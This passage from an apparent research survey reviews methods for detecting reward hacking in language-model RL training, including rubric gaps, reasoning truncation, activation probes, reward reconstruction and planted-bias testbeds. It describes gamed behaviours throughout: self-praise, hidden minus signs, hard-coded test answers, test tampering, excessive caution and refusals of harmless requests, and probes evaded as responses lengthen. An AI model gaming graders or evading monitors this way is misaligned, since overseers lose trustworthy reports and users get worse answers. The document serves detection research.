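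At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the generator's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The generator then calculates the log-probability of each answer twice, with the rubric in context and without it. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average per token, and the gap is

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

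The generator sampled the answers with the rubric in its context, so they are usually less probable without it and the gap is negative. A gap near zero means the rubric hardly changes what the generator writes.

With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence from the generator's answers with the rubric to its answers without it. (The estimate is approximate, because each answer is divided by its own length.) In an invented example, the rubric asks for a dose and the generator has only two possible answers. One states the dose, and the other says "take as directed", which a weak grader also accepts. With the rubric in view, the generator states the dose 80% of the time. If it does so 30% of the time without the rubric, the gap is

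0.8 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.2) = −0.53

| Stage of training | States the dose, rubric shown | States the dose, rubric hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 30% | −0.53 |
| After learning to state doses | 80% | 60% | −0.09 |
| After learning that the vague phrase also earns credit | 80% | 40% | −0.33 |

The weak grader's score wouldn't fall in the last row, but the gap widens again.

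In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score over training at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, then levelled off or widened. Under the strong grader, it kept narrowing until the end. In every run, the gap's best checkpoint was within 100 steps of the panel's best, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint.

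The timing is better evidence than the correlations. Any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten have a high correlation, even if one turns down at the end and the other doesn't.

The timing also held for larger generators trained against the weak grader on medical prompts. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the gap was smallest at the same checkpoint the panel scored highest. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the two checkpoints were 75 steps apart. Stopping where the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping where the training grader's score was highest, so the choice of signal made little difference in these runs.

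The gap could also close simply because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade these answers at ten checkpoints in both weak-grader runs. Their scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, far above those of the ordinary answers.

Longer answers don't explain why the gap closes, because answers grew most under the weak grader, where the gap stopped closing. In medicine, they became 4.1 times as long under the weak grader and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. Length could still explain why the gap widens again.

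### What the gap can't detect

Mahmoud and colleagues validated the gap against the panel they had used for everything else, so any mistakes the panel makes carry over to the validation. The HealthBench score provides a little outside support. In the medical run with the weak grader, it peaked at step 200, close to step 250, where the gap was smallest.

A more basic limitation is that the gap doesn't test the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the untrained model when grading without the rubric.

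The gap also depends on how the generator interprets the rubric. If the generator, like the grader, counts naming a drug as meeting a criterion about its dose, its answers will leave out the dose even with the rubric, and the gap can close without the criterion being met. The method also needs written criteria, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model that returns only a number.

### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

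Many generators write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may reveal an exploit, but it can also look legitimate when the generator is gaming the grader. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) therefore ignore the content of the reasoning and measure how much of it the generator needed. They assume that exploiting a grader usually takes less work than solving the problem.

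Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the generator answer immediately. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each point and records the share that the training grader rewards. It then plots this share against the fraction of the reasoning that was kept, and takes the area under the curve. Here are two invented responses that both earn the full reward in the end:

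| Reasoning kept | Honest solution | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.28 | 0.98 |

TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the generator's average before training, when Wang and colleagues assume the generator was not gaming the grader.

TRACE was tested on planted loopholes. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, which a reader of the reasoning would easily miss. When TRACE cut the reasoning short, the answers were already negative.

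The baseline was a separate language model that read the full reasoning and judged whether it was honest. With the leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 on a 3-billion-parameter generator, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter reader. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reader scored below 0.1. When only some of the mathematics problems had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the starting model changed in much the same way in gamed and honest runs, so neither would have detected the gaming.

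Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for an unknown loophole. They sorted responses into two clusters by area and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the leaked problem numbers. However, they had already told it in the instructions that gamed cases typically have hints at the start of the question, which makes the result less impressive.

### Why open-ended tasks are harder

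All of these graders were programs with planted faults or correct programs with leaked answers. TRACE suits such tasks because an honest generator can't get the reward without working through the problem. Wang and colleagues noticed that models relied less on their reasoning for multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles with few possible answers, where they could guess.

TRACE probably works worse on open-ended writing, because a capable model can write a decent answer about, say, blood pressure tablets with no reasoning at all. Suppose a judge gives that answer 0.6 wherever the reasoning is cut off, and 0.8 once the generator has learned to add self-praise. The area TRACE measures rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but it would rise just as much if the generator had learned to give better advice. When reasoning contributes little to the score, TRACE only reproduces the proxy score.

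Some exploits also leave no reasoning to measure. One small model learned that the grader accepted any program containing the word "else", and stopped reasoning altogether. The threshold is too high if the generator was already gaming the grader before training. In that case, Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold on a few examples believed to be free of loopholes.

TRACE needs the generator's reasoning and a way to interrupt it, but no access to the generator's weights. It also needs many extra gradings per response, for example 50 if it samples five answers at each of ten cut-off points.

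### Similarity of hidden states

A generator's *hidden states* are the vectors it computes in each layer as it processes a text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tested whether these vectors separate gamed responses from normal ones. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers hand-picked eight gamed and eight normal responses written during training. They ran these through Llama-3-8B, averaged the last layer's vectors over each response's tokens, and compared the averages using cosine similarity.

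| Pairs of responses | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both gamed | 0.67 |
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| One gamed, one normal | 0.45 |

Gamed responses were more similar to each other than to normal ones. But normal responses were even more similar to each other, so a developer can't detect gaming by looking for a group of similar responses. To classify a new response, the developer would have to compare it with examples of both kinds, and the paper doesn't report how accurate that would be.

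The researchers could also tell gamed responses from normal ones by reading them. The paper's example of an exploit is a habit of apologising, and an embedding of the text from any other model might have separated apologetic responses as well as the hidden states did. To show that hidden states add information beyond the text, an experiment would need gamed and normal responses that look alike to a reader.

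### Detectors trained on activations

Most work on internal signals trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the model's activations. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation over honest examples from the average over gamed ones, then measures how far a new response's activation lies along the resulting direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) found that such probes could easily monitor for gaming.

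Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a more elaborate detector for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of gaming simple evaluation criteria. They then extracted features from both copies' activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features out of many. Using these features, they trained a classifier to tell which copy had produced each token. The detector averaged the classifier's estimates over the whole response.

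The detector achieved F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, when tested on new copies of the model whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% gaming examples. This is encouraging because the detector had not been trained on output from these copies. But its training labels recorded which copy wrote the text, not whether each response was gamed, so it may partly have learned the difference in style between the two sets of training data.

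In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled individual responses instead. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems and used GPT-5.4 to check most of them for shortcuts, such as rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected output. Their best detector combined activations with simple features of the finished code. It scored a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time. This accuracy may not carry over to a learned grader, because the graders in the study were programs and many of the shortcuts involved tampering.

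Their finding about labels is more likely to carry over to learned graders. When they trained detectors only on shortcuts that fooled the grader, the detectors were poor at recognising attempts in general. On problems where the model could edit the tests, the equivalent figures ranged from 13% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Labelling every attempt, successful or not, raised these figures to 96% or more. With a learned grader, a developer should likewise label a response that flatters the judge as gaming, even if it scored low.

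### Length and drift

A detector also has to turn many token-level readings into one verdict. Suppose an exploit takes up 20 tokens that each score 0.9, and every other token scores 0.1. The average is 0.18 for a 200-token response but 0.12 for a 1,000-token response, so the exploit raises the average less in longer responses. The average of the eight highest readings, which Jiang and colleagues use in one of their detectors, is 0.9 for both.

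*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes that used the average activation or only the last token's activation were highly sensitive to length and easy to evade as responses grew during training. A probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily was more robust. Reading only one part of a response could also miss the signal, which Wilhelm and colleagues found was strongest early in the reasoning of their Llama model and late in that of their Qwen model.

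The generator's activations also change as it trains. In one comparison of hidden states, the same response produced noticeably different ones at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240. A probe fitted at the start of a run may therefore become less accurate even if the generator is not trained against it, so a developer should recheck the probe on labelled responses from later checkpoints.

### What has to be true for a probe to work

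A probe can find an exploit only if the generator's activations differ between the exploit and honest work. That is plausible when a model copies a leaked answer instead of solving the problem, but less so for many exploits of learned graders. For example, a generator may learn that confident, specific claims earn high scores. If its activations don't distinguish the false claims from the true ones, a probe can't detect the exploit. A probe can easily detect headers and bold text, but whether they are an exploit depends on how much the grader overrates them, and the generator's activations may not contain that information.

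The labelled examples also have to resemble the exploits that appear later. Training the probe on a broader concept can reduce this dependence. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used 80 pairs of everyday sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. The sentences in each pair differed only in the concept. Directions calculated from 60 of the pairs correctly classified the other 20, and the researchers then tracked these directions in a model's activations throughout training. But classifying these sentences is much easier than detecting gaming, and a generator that pads its answers may not be representing anything like deception.

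Some evidence suggests that what a model learns about gaming transfers between tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* took activation directions found in coding agents and used them to adjust a model's activations while it answered in ordinary language, which also reduced gaming there. This should not have worked if the directions represented only coding tricks. However, a direction that reduces gaming may not detect it accurately.

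### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

A developer can also infer the reward from how training changed the generator. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this using only responses sampled before and after training. In theory, training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a plain answer falls from 4% to 2% and one full of caveats rises from 1% to 4%. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −0.69 and 1.39, so the answer with caveats must have had a reward 2.08 higher, in units set by the strength of the penalty.

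No one can estimate these probabilities for every possible response, so Beigi and colleagues train a network on a simpler task. The network scores five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. They prove that the optimal scores for this task differ from the reward only by a constant for each prompt.

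A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from separate features. The method finds exploits by comparing each feature's average contribution on known gamed responses with its usual contribution. If a feature normally contributes 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contributes 0.7 on gamed responses, it is 3 standard deviations above its usual contribution. This exceeds the cutoff of 2, so the method flags the feature. GPT-4o names each flagged feature by reading the text that activates it most.

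Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on Llama-2-7B with five reward models they already had. The rank correlation between the real and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 preferred these to the originals in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

The next table shows how well the flagged features detected gamed responses. Each figure is the probability that a gamed response scores higher than an ordinary one.

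| Kind of gaming | Flagged features | Training grader's score | Simple rule for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising a synthetic proxy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Excessive length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The method flagged 22 features related to excessive length, including needless elaboration, restatement and unnecessary caveats. It also flagged 19 related to excessive caution, such as stock refusals and hedging.

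To rule out flukes, a test drew 1,000 random sets of ordinary responses and counted how often each flagged feature's contribution was as high as on the responses labelled as gamed. The features passed after a correction for testing many features at once. This shows that the features are more active in the labelled responses, but not that they are exploits. A feature for medical vocabulary would also pass if most of the labelled responses were about medicine.

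Retraining gives better evidence. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about as many harmful ones. The features must have caused much of the excessive caution.

The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled gamed responses, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the gaming looks like. Overlong examples, unsurprisingly, led to features for padding. But the reconstruction needs no labels, so a developer could list the features that contribute most to the reconstructed reward and look for any that shouldn't be there. Nobody has tested how reliably people would spot them.

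### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the generator | What else it needs | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap | Log-probabilities | A written rubric | A whole run |
| TRACE | Its reasoning, and a way to cut it off | The training grader and the starting generator | Single responses |
| Hidden-state similarity | Activations | Gamed and normal examples | Single responses |
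| Probes | Activations | Labelled examples of gaming or a related concept | Single responses, even unfinished ones |
| IR³ | Text from before and after training | About 50,000 prompts, and 100–500 gamed examples | Features and single responses |

Developers who train their own generator already have its activations and log-probabilities, but labelled examples are scarcer. The gap and TRACE don't need any, so they are the easier methods to start with. The gap suits rubric-graded writing, and TRACE suits problems that take real work to solve. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read the replies can use only IR³, and even that requires access to the model from before training, which companies often don't release.

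## Testing detectors on known exploits

To measure how often a detector is wrong, a developer needs outputs for which someone knows whether the model gamed the grader. In ordinary training nobody knows this, so researchers plant a bias in the grader, ask people to label outputs, or use tasks with an exact check that stays hidden from the generator.

### Where the truth comes from

A researcher who plants a bias knows which feature the grader overrates and can count how often the generator produces it. But planted biases tend to be simple, such as a bonus for a certain phrase, and usually come one at a time. A real grader has many biases, including some nobody has thought of.

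Human labels can cover exploits that nobody planted, if the labellers recognise them. A confident false statement that fools a judge may fool a labeller too. Labels are also expensive, so labelled sets are small, and good results on them can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned it on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched only 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54 and all counted equally, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Some experiments save money by replacing people with a language model, as the outlier studies did with GPT-4, but the labels then miss any exploits that the model fails to recognise.

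An exact check, such as an answer key, takes little effort to run and labels responses nearly perfectly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained generators on mathematics problems with whole-number answers and hid a rule-based checker from them. The checker agreed with a blind human review on 195 of 200 responses. But exact checks exist mainly for tasks that don't need a learned grader, so they can't label, for example, self-praise in medical advice.

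Some tests combine these sources. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits in such a way that a program can tell whether a model used one.

### A judge with a planted bias

Wang and colleagues, who describe a judge's score as the sum of quality, bias and noise, built a testbed on that idea. They call it CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One judge scores each response against its rubric, and a second judge looks only for a chosen feature. The training reward is

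reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a response with a clean score of 0.6 earns 1.1 if it also praises itself.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. On each, they gave a bonus for one of four features at a time (certain words, a fixed format, a warm tone or self-praise). Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features are so rare in those tasks that the model seldom earned the bonus by chance.

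Both judges are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, so the clean score excludes the planted bonus but still contains any biases the model already had. If the model overrates long answers, the clean score will rise as answers get longer. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is small compared with the bonus of 0.5, but it doesn't rule out a bias that grows during training.

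Benchmark scores provide some outside evidence of damage. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the generator's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Generators trained with bonuses for certain words and for tone still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively. On an instruction-following benchmark, all three generators that gamed the judge on VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to between 23.7 and 27.3.

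### Defining the onset

To test whether a detector can date the onset of gaming, Wang and colleagues needed a reference date for each run. They calculated it from two signals:

- **The reward gap** is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score. Since each bonus adds 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earned it.
- **Shortcut prevalence** is the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature, according to fixed text-matching rules.

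They smoothed both signals over five steps and looked for the first step at which both passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences from 15% to 30%. The reference onset is the most common result, and the range runs from the earliest result to the latest.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Reference onset | Range | Odds ratio |
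|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Both signals count the same feature, and neither measures whether quality has stalled. The clean score cancels out of the reward gap, so the gap equals half the share of responses that earned the bonus. The reference onset is therefore the step at which the exploit became common, which may come before it does any harm. That step is still a useful target for a detector, but this standard for gaming is looser than one that requires quality to stall or fall. Lyu and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a response as gamed only if it matches a known exploit, the judge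 accepts it and the hidden checker marks it wrong.

### Why some exploits appear sooner

The last column of the table shows how closely each feature went with good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues took the first 60 steps, counted a response as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and calculated

odds ratio = (odds that a good response has the feature) / (odds that a poor response has it)

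Suppose 20 of 100 good responses contain a phrase and 10 of 100 poor ones do. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 and 10/90 = 0.11, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Ordinary training makes good responses more likely, so it also makes the phrase more common, even without a bonus for it. When there is a bonus, the generator therefore receives it more often and learns the exploit sooner. If the phrase mostly appears in poor responses, training for quality makes it less common.

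The six runs roughly fit this explanation, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the odds ratio and the onset. But the two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets, so something else about self-praise could have delayed the onset. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the runs with different bonuses, and these fit less well. With a bonus of 1.0, format on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.95 and an onset at step 262, while certain words on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.87, and a much earlier onset, at step 70. With a bonus of 0.3, the run with the lower ratio again had the earlier onset.

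Lyu and colleagues tested a more direct explanation using flaws that real judges already had. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers define a pattern's *exposure* as the average number of rewards it earns per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share that contain the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 20% of the time has an exposure of about 2.0 (256 × 0.04 × 0.2). A pattern that appears in 1% of responses but fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the generator should exploit the rarer pattern first.

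The small generator almost never produced these patterns naturally (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 of them at controlled rates. They then trained it against seven judges. Gaming appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern the generator produced most often came first in only 2.

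This is stronger evidence than the odds ratios, because the researchers controlled how common each pattern was and recorded their predictions before training. Developers can also use it to choose which exploits to test a detector on. But the patterns were known in advance, and most would be obvious to anyone who read a few outputs.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. When honest attempts usually fail, an accepted exploit scores far above its group's average and gets a large positive update. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an exploit counts about 2.6 times as much on their hard problems as on their easy ones. A detector test that uses only easy prompts may therefore contain no gaming.

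### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used the six CHERRL runs to test their own detector, the *Reward Hacking Detection Agent*. The agent is a language model with tools for reading a training log, running Python and keeping track of hypotheses. The log contains prompts, responses, rubrics, step numbers and training scores, but not the clean scores or bonuses. The agent typically compares responses from early and late in training, guesses the exploit, measures how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when it became common.

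They compared this agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on four different models. They also tested two fixed monitors that read three examples of the generator's reasoning and answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing them. The table shows the total gap between each detector's dates and the reference onsets, over the runs in which it raised an alarm.

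| Detector | Runs missed | Total distance (steps) | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 82 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 84 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 104 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 136 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 0 | 274 | 180 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 0 | 420 | 302 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 217 | 146 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 | 300 | 188 |

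The best version of the detection agent was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Most of the total error came from the format run on VerInstruct, where the exploit spread gradually and the agent's date was still within the reference range.

The fairest test of the agent's design is a comparison with Claude Code using the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, and the agent's advantage in that comparison depends on one run. In that run, which tested the "certain words" exploit on VerInstruct, the detection agent's estimate of the onset was off by 16 steps and Claude Code's by 104. Over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer, with a total error of 94 steps against the detection agent's 104. The evidence that a purpose-built agent dates onsets better than a general one is therefore weak, although both clearly did better than the fixed monitors.

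The detection agent was also better at identifying when an exploit began than what it was. On the HealthBench run that rewarded a friendly closing phrase, one version of the agent identified the onset to within five steps but described the exploit as increasing response length, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. The other version identified the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described it as a format template. A developer who relied on these descriptions might try to fix the wrong problem.

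### Comparing early outputs with late ones

In all three HealthBench runs, the fixed monitors missed the exploits, which were friendly closings and self-praise. A medical answer that ends by inviting further questions looks normal on its own, and becomes suspicious only when that ending was rare at step 50 and appears in most high-scoring answers at step 150. Giving the fixed monitors the training scores did not help, probably because a high score for one polite answer doesn't look suspicious either.

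Outputs from the middle of training also matter if the developer wants to know when the exploit began. In an exploratory test, a version of the detection agent running on an older model mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It identified the exploit but put the onset at step 631 instead of step 116.

Comparison also helps when nobody needs a date. As Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found, GPT-5.2 achieved an F1 score of 45% when it judged transcripts of coding agents one at a time, and 63% when it judged them in groups. Their benchmark has 517 transcripts, which a language model wrote and software engineers checked. (It is called TRACE, but has nothing to do with the method that cuts off a generator's reasoning.)

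The models were also better at identifying the kind of exploit when more of the group was honest. In a training run that has gone wrong, most late outputs may contain the exploit, so a batch of them would include few honest examples for comparison. Earlier outputs can supply more.

### Healthy runs and false alarms

The detection agent can finish without raising an alarm, but its false-alarm rate is unknown because every run in the detector comparison contained gaming. A detector that raised an alarm on every training log would also have missed none of these runs. For CHERRL's two runs without gaming, Wang and colleagues plot training curves but report no detector results.

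Two runs without gaming would be too few to measure a detector's false-alarm rate. A detector that raised false alarms on half of such runs would have a one-in-four chance of passing both. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues produced 24 runs without gaming, and that detector would almost certainly raise a false alarm on at least one of them.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could detect gaming in individual responses and transcripts, using about 5,000 examples from existing labelled datasets. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the honest examples and GPT-5 Nano 35%. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools than on the other material. Much of the data involves cheating on coding tests rather than fooling a learned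 grader, and the labels come from the original datasets, along with any errors in them.

Quan and colleagues also trained a small model as a detector. The table shows the probability that it rated a gamed response as more suspicious than an honest one.

| Test material | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the datasets used in training | 0.783 | 0.997 |
| A dataset left out of training (average of six) | 0.859 | 0.895 |
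| The left-out dataset with the worst result | 0.869 | 0.729 |

A detector can look nearly perfect on data like its training data and do less well on data from a new source. A developer who reads that a detector is 99% accurate should therefore check whether the test exploits came from the same source as the training exploits.

### Hidden tests for coding agents

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared several detectors on coding agents. The agents received 154 hard programming problems, each with some visible test cases and up to ten hidden ones. An agent can game the visible tests by writing their answers into its program, but the program should then fail the hidden tests. Language-model judges also read the finished programs, and people reviewed every case that any method flagged.

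Hidden tests were an imperfect way to identify gaming. Three commercial agents produced 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these gamed the tests, three used rules of thumb that work only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three programs relied on rules of thumb but passed the hidden tests. Some agents wrote test answers into their programs and still failed the visible tests, so checking only programs that pass would miss these attempts.

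The best judges did better. GPT-5 read 308 programs, missed 2 of the 12 that gamed the tests and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. Both missed programs were written for a problem with an incorrect test case, which GPT-5 could not see. But people checked only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed probably wouldn't appear among the 12. The judges' task was also easier than detecting gaming of a learned grader, because a list of stored answers is visible in the code, while a false medical claim looks much like a true one.

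### Training a detector on generated exploits

When labelled exploits are scarce, a developer can train a model to produce more. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker learns to write responses that score highly and escape detection. The Auditor reads the reward model's second-to-last layer and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred.

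Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good, so the method has to choose which ones to treat as exploits. It does this by calculating

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the response people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C is the cosine similarity, in the reward model's activations, between the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's. For example, a response with a G of 2 gets a suspicion of 0.2 if C is 0.9, and 1.8 if C is 0.1. A response is therefore suspicious if it scores very well but does not resemble the response people preferred.

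Beigi and colleagues tested this on excessive agreement with the user, excessive length and cheating on coding tests. The next table shows how well the Auditor detected exploits, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tested on | Trained on the same kind | Trained on another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or length | 0.79–0.82 | 0.75–0.77 (trained on the other of the two) |
| Coding, or trained on coding | 0.84 | 0.55–0.62 |

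An Auditor trained on excessive agreement is also useful for detecting excessive length, but it is barely better than guessing at detecting coding exploits. Generated exploits therefore help most if they resemble the real ones.

Beigi and colleagues also report false positive rates of 4.4–6.8% and false negative rates of 5.2–8.6% for high-scoring responses. These rates can't come from the same test responses as the table. For coding, they are 5.6% and 5.2%, so 94.4% of honest responses and 94.8% of exploits fall on the correct side of the threshold. The detector would then correctly order a random pair of one honest response and one exploit at least 0.944 × 0.948 = 89.5% of the time, which is more than the table's 0.84 for coding. The low error rates presumably describe an easier set of responses.

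The honest examples also came from a human preference dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor may partly have learned to recognise who wrote a response. But that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspected exploits in a new training run, excessive agreement fell from 67.6% to 36.4%, while the helpfulness score hardly changed (79.2 to 78.6). An Auditor that treated everything a model wrote as an exploit would not have reduced agreement so much while leaving helpfulness almost the same.

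### What an alarm means when gaming is rare

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of honest and gamed responses, but the share of gamed responses in training can be almost anything. In the EvilGenie experiments, OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers into 0.7% of its programs for problems with sound tests. On nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected some valid answers, it did so 44% of the time.

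This share determines how far a developer can trust an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 82% of gamed responses, about the recall that Shihab and colleagues reported for their detectors, and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Here is what happens when it reads 10,000 responses:

| Share gamed | Gamed responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 495 | 14% |
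| 5% | 410 | 475 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,640 | 400 | 80% |
| 50% | 4,100 | 250 | 94% |

The same detector's flags are correct 94% of the time on a balanced test set, but only 14% of the time when 1% of responses are gamed. Early in a training run, when gaming is still rare, most of its flags will be false alarms. Catching every exploit would raise the 14% only to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 62%.

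Even when most flags are wrong, a developer can use the flag rate to track changes in gaming. This detector flags 5.8% of responses when 1% are gamed and 20.4% when 20% are, a rise that would be easy to see. To estimate the share gamed, the developer can subtract the 5% false-alarm rate from the flag rate and divide by 0.77 (the 82% detection rate minus the 5% false-alarm rate). The estimate is unreliable when gaming is rare. If the false-alarm rate drifts from 5% to 6% because honest answers have grown longer, the estimate will be about one percentage point too high.

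A developer who needs to decide about individual responses can run a second detector on everything the first one flags. With the same error rates and 1% of responses gamed, the second detector keeps 67 of the 82 correct flags and only 25 of the 495 false ones, so 73% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes.

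## How training weakens a check

If two detectors make unrelated mistakes, a developer can use the second to filter out the first one's false alarms. But developers usually measure how related the mistakes are before training, and training can change how related they are. This can happen when a developer teaches the training grader to imitate the reference grader, adds a check to the reward, or keeps using a check to choose between models. All three give the generator a chance to adapt to the check's errors.

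### A grader that learns from its reference

Large models are expensive to run as graders, so developers often train a smaller one on a large model's verdicts. The large model is then an obvious reference for checking whether the smaller one has been gamed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how well this check works.

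One experiment used gpt-oss-120b as the reference, which scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. These scores were used to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all built on Qwen3 models. Three small generators were then trained against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Some judges gave a score straight away, while others reasoned in writing first. Some of the reasoning judges learned only from a reward for matching gpt-oss-120b's score. The reward was 1 − (error/9)², so a score that was off by 3 received 0.89. The other reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning (*distillation*) and then trained with the same reward.

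In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | What it learned from gpt-oss-120b | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | Scores and rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
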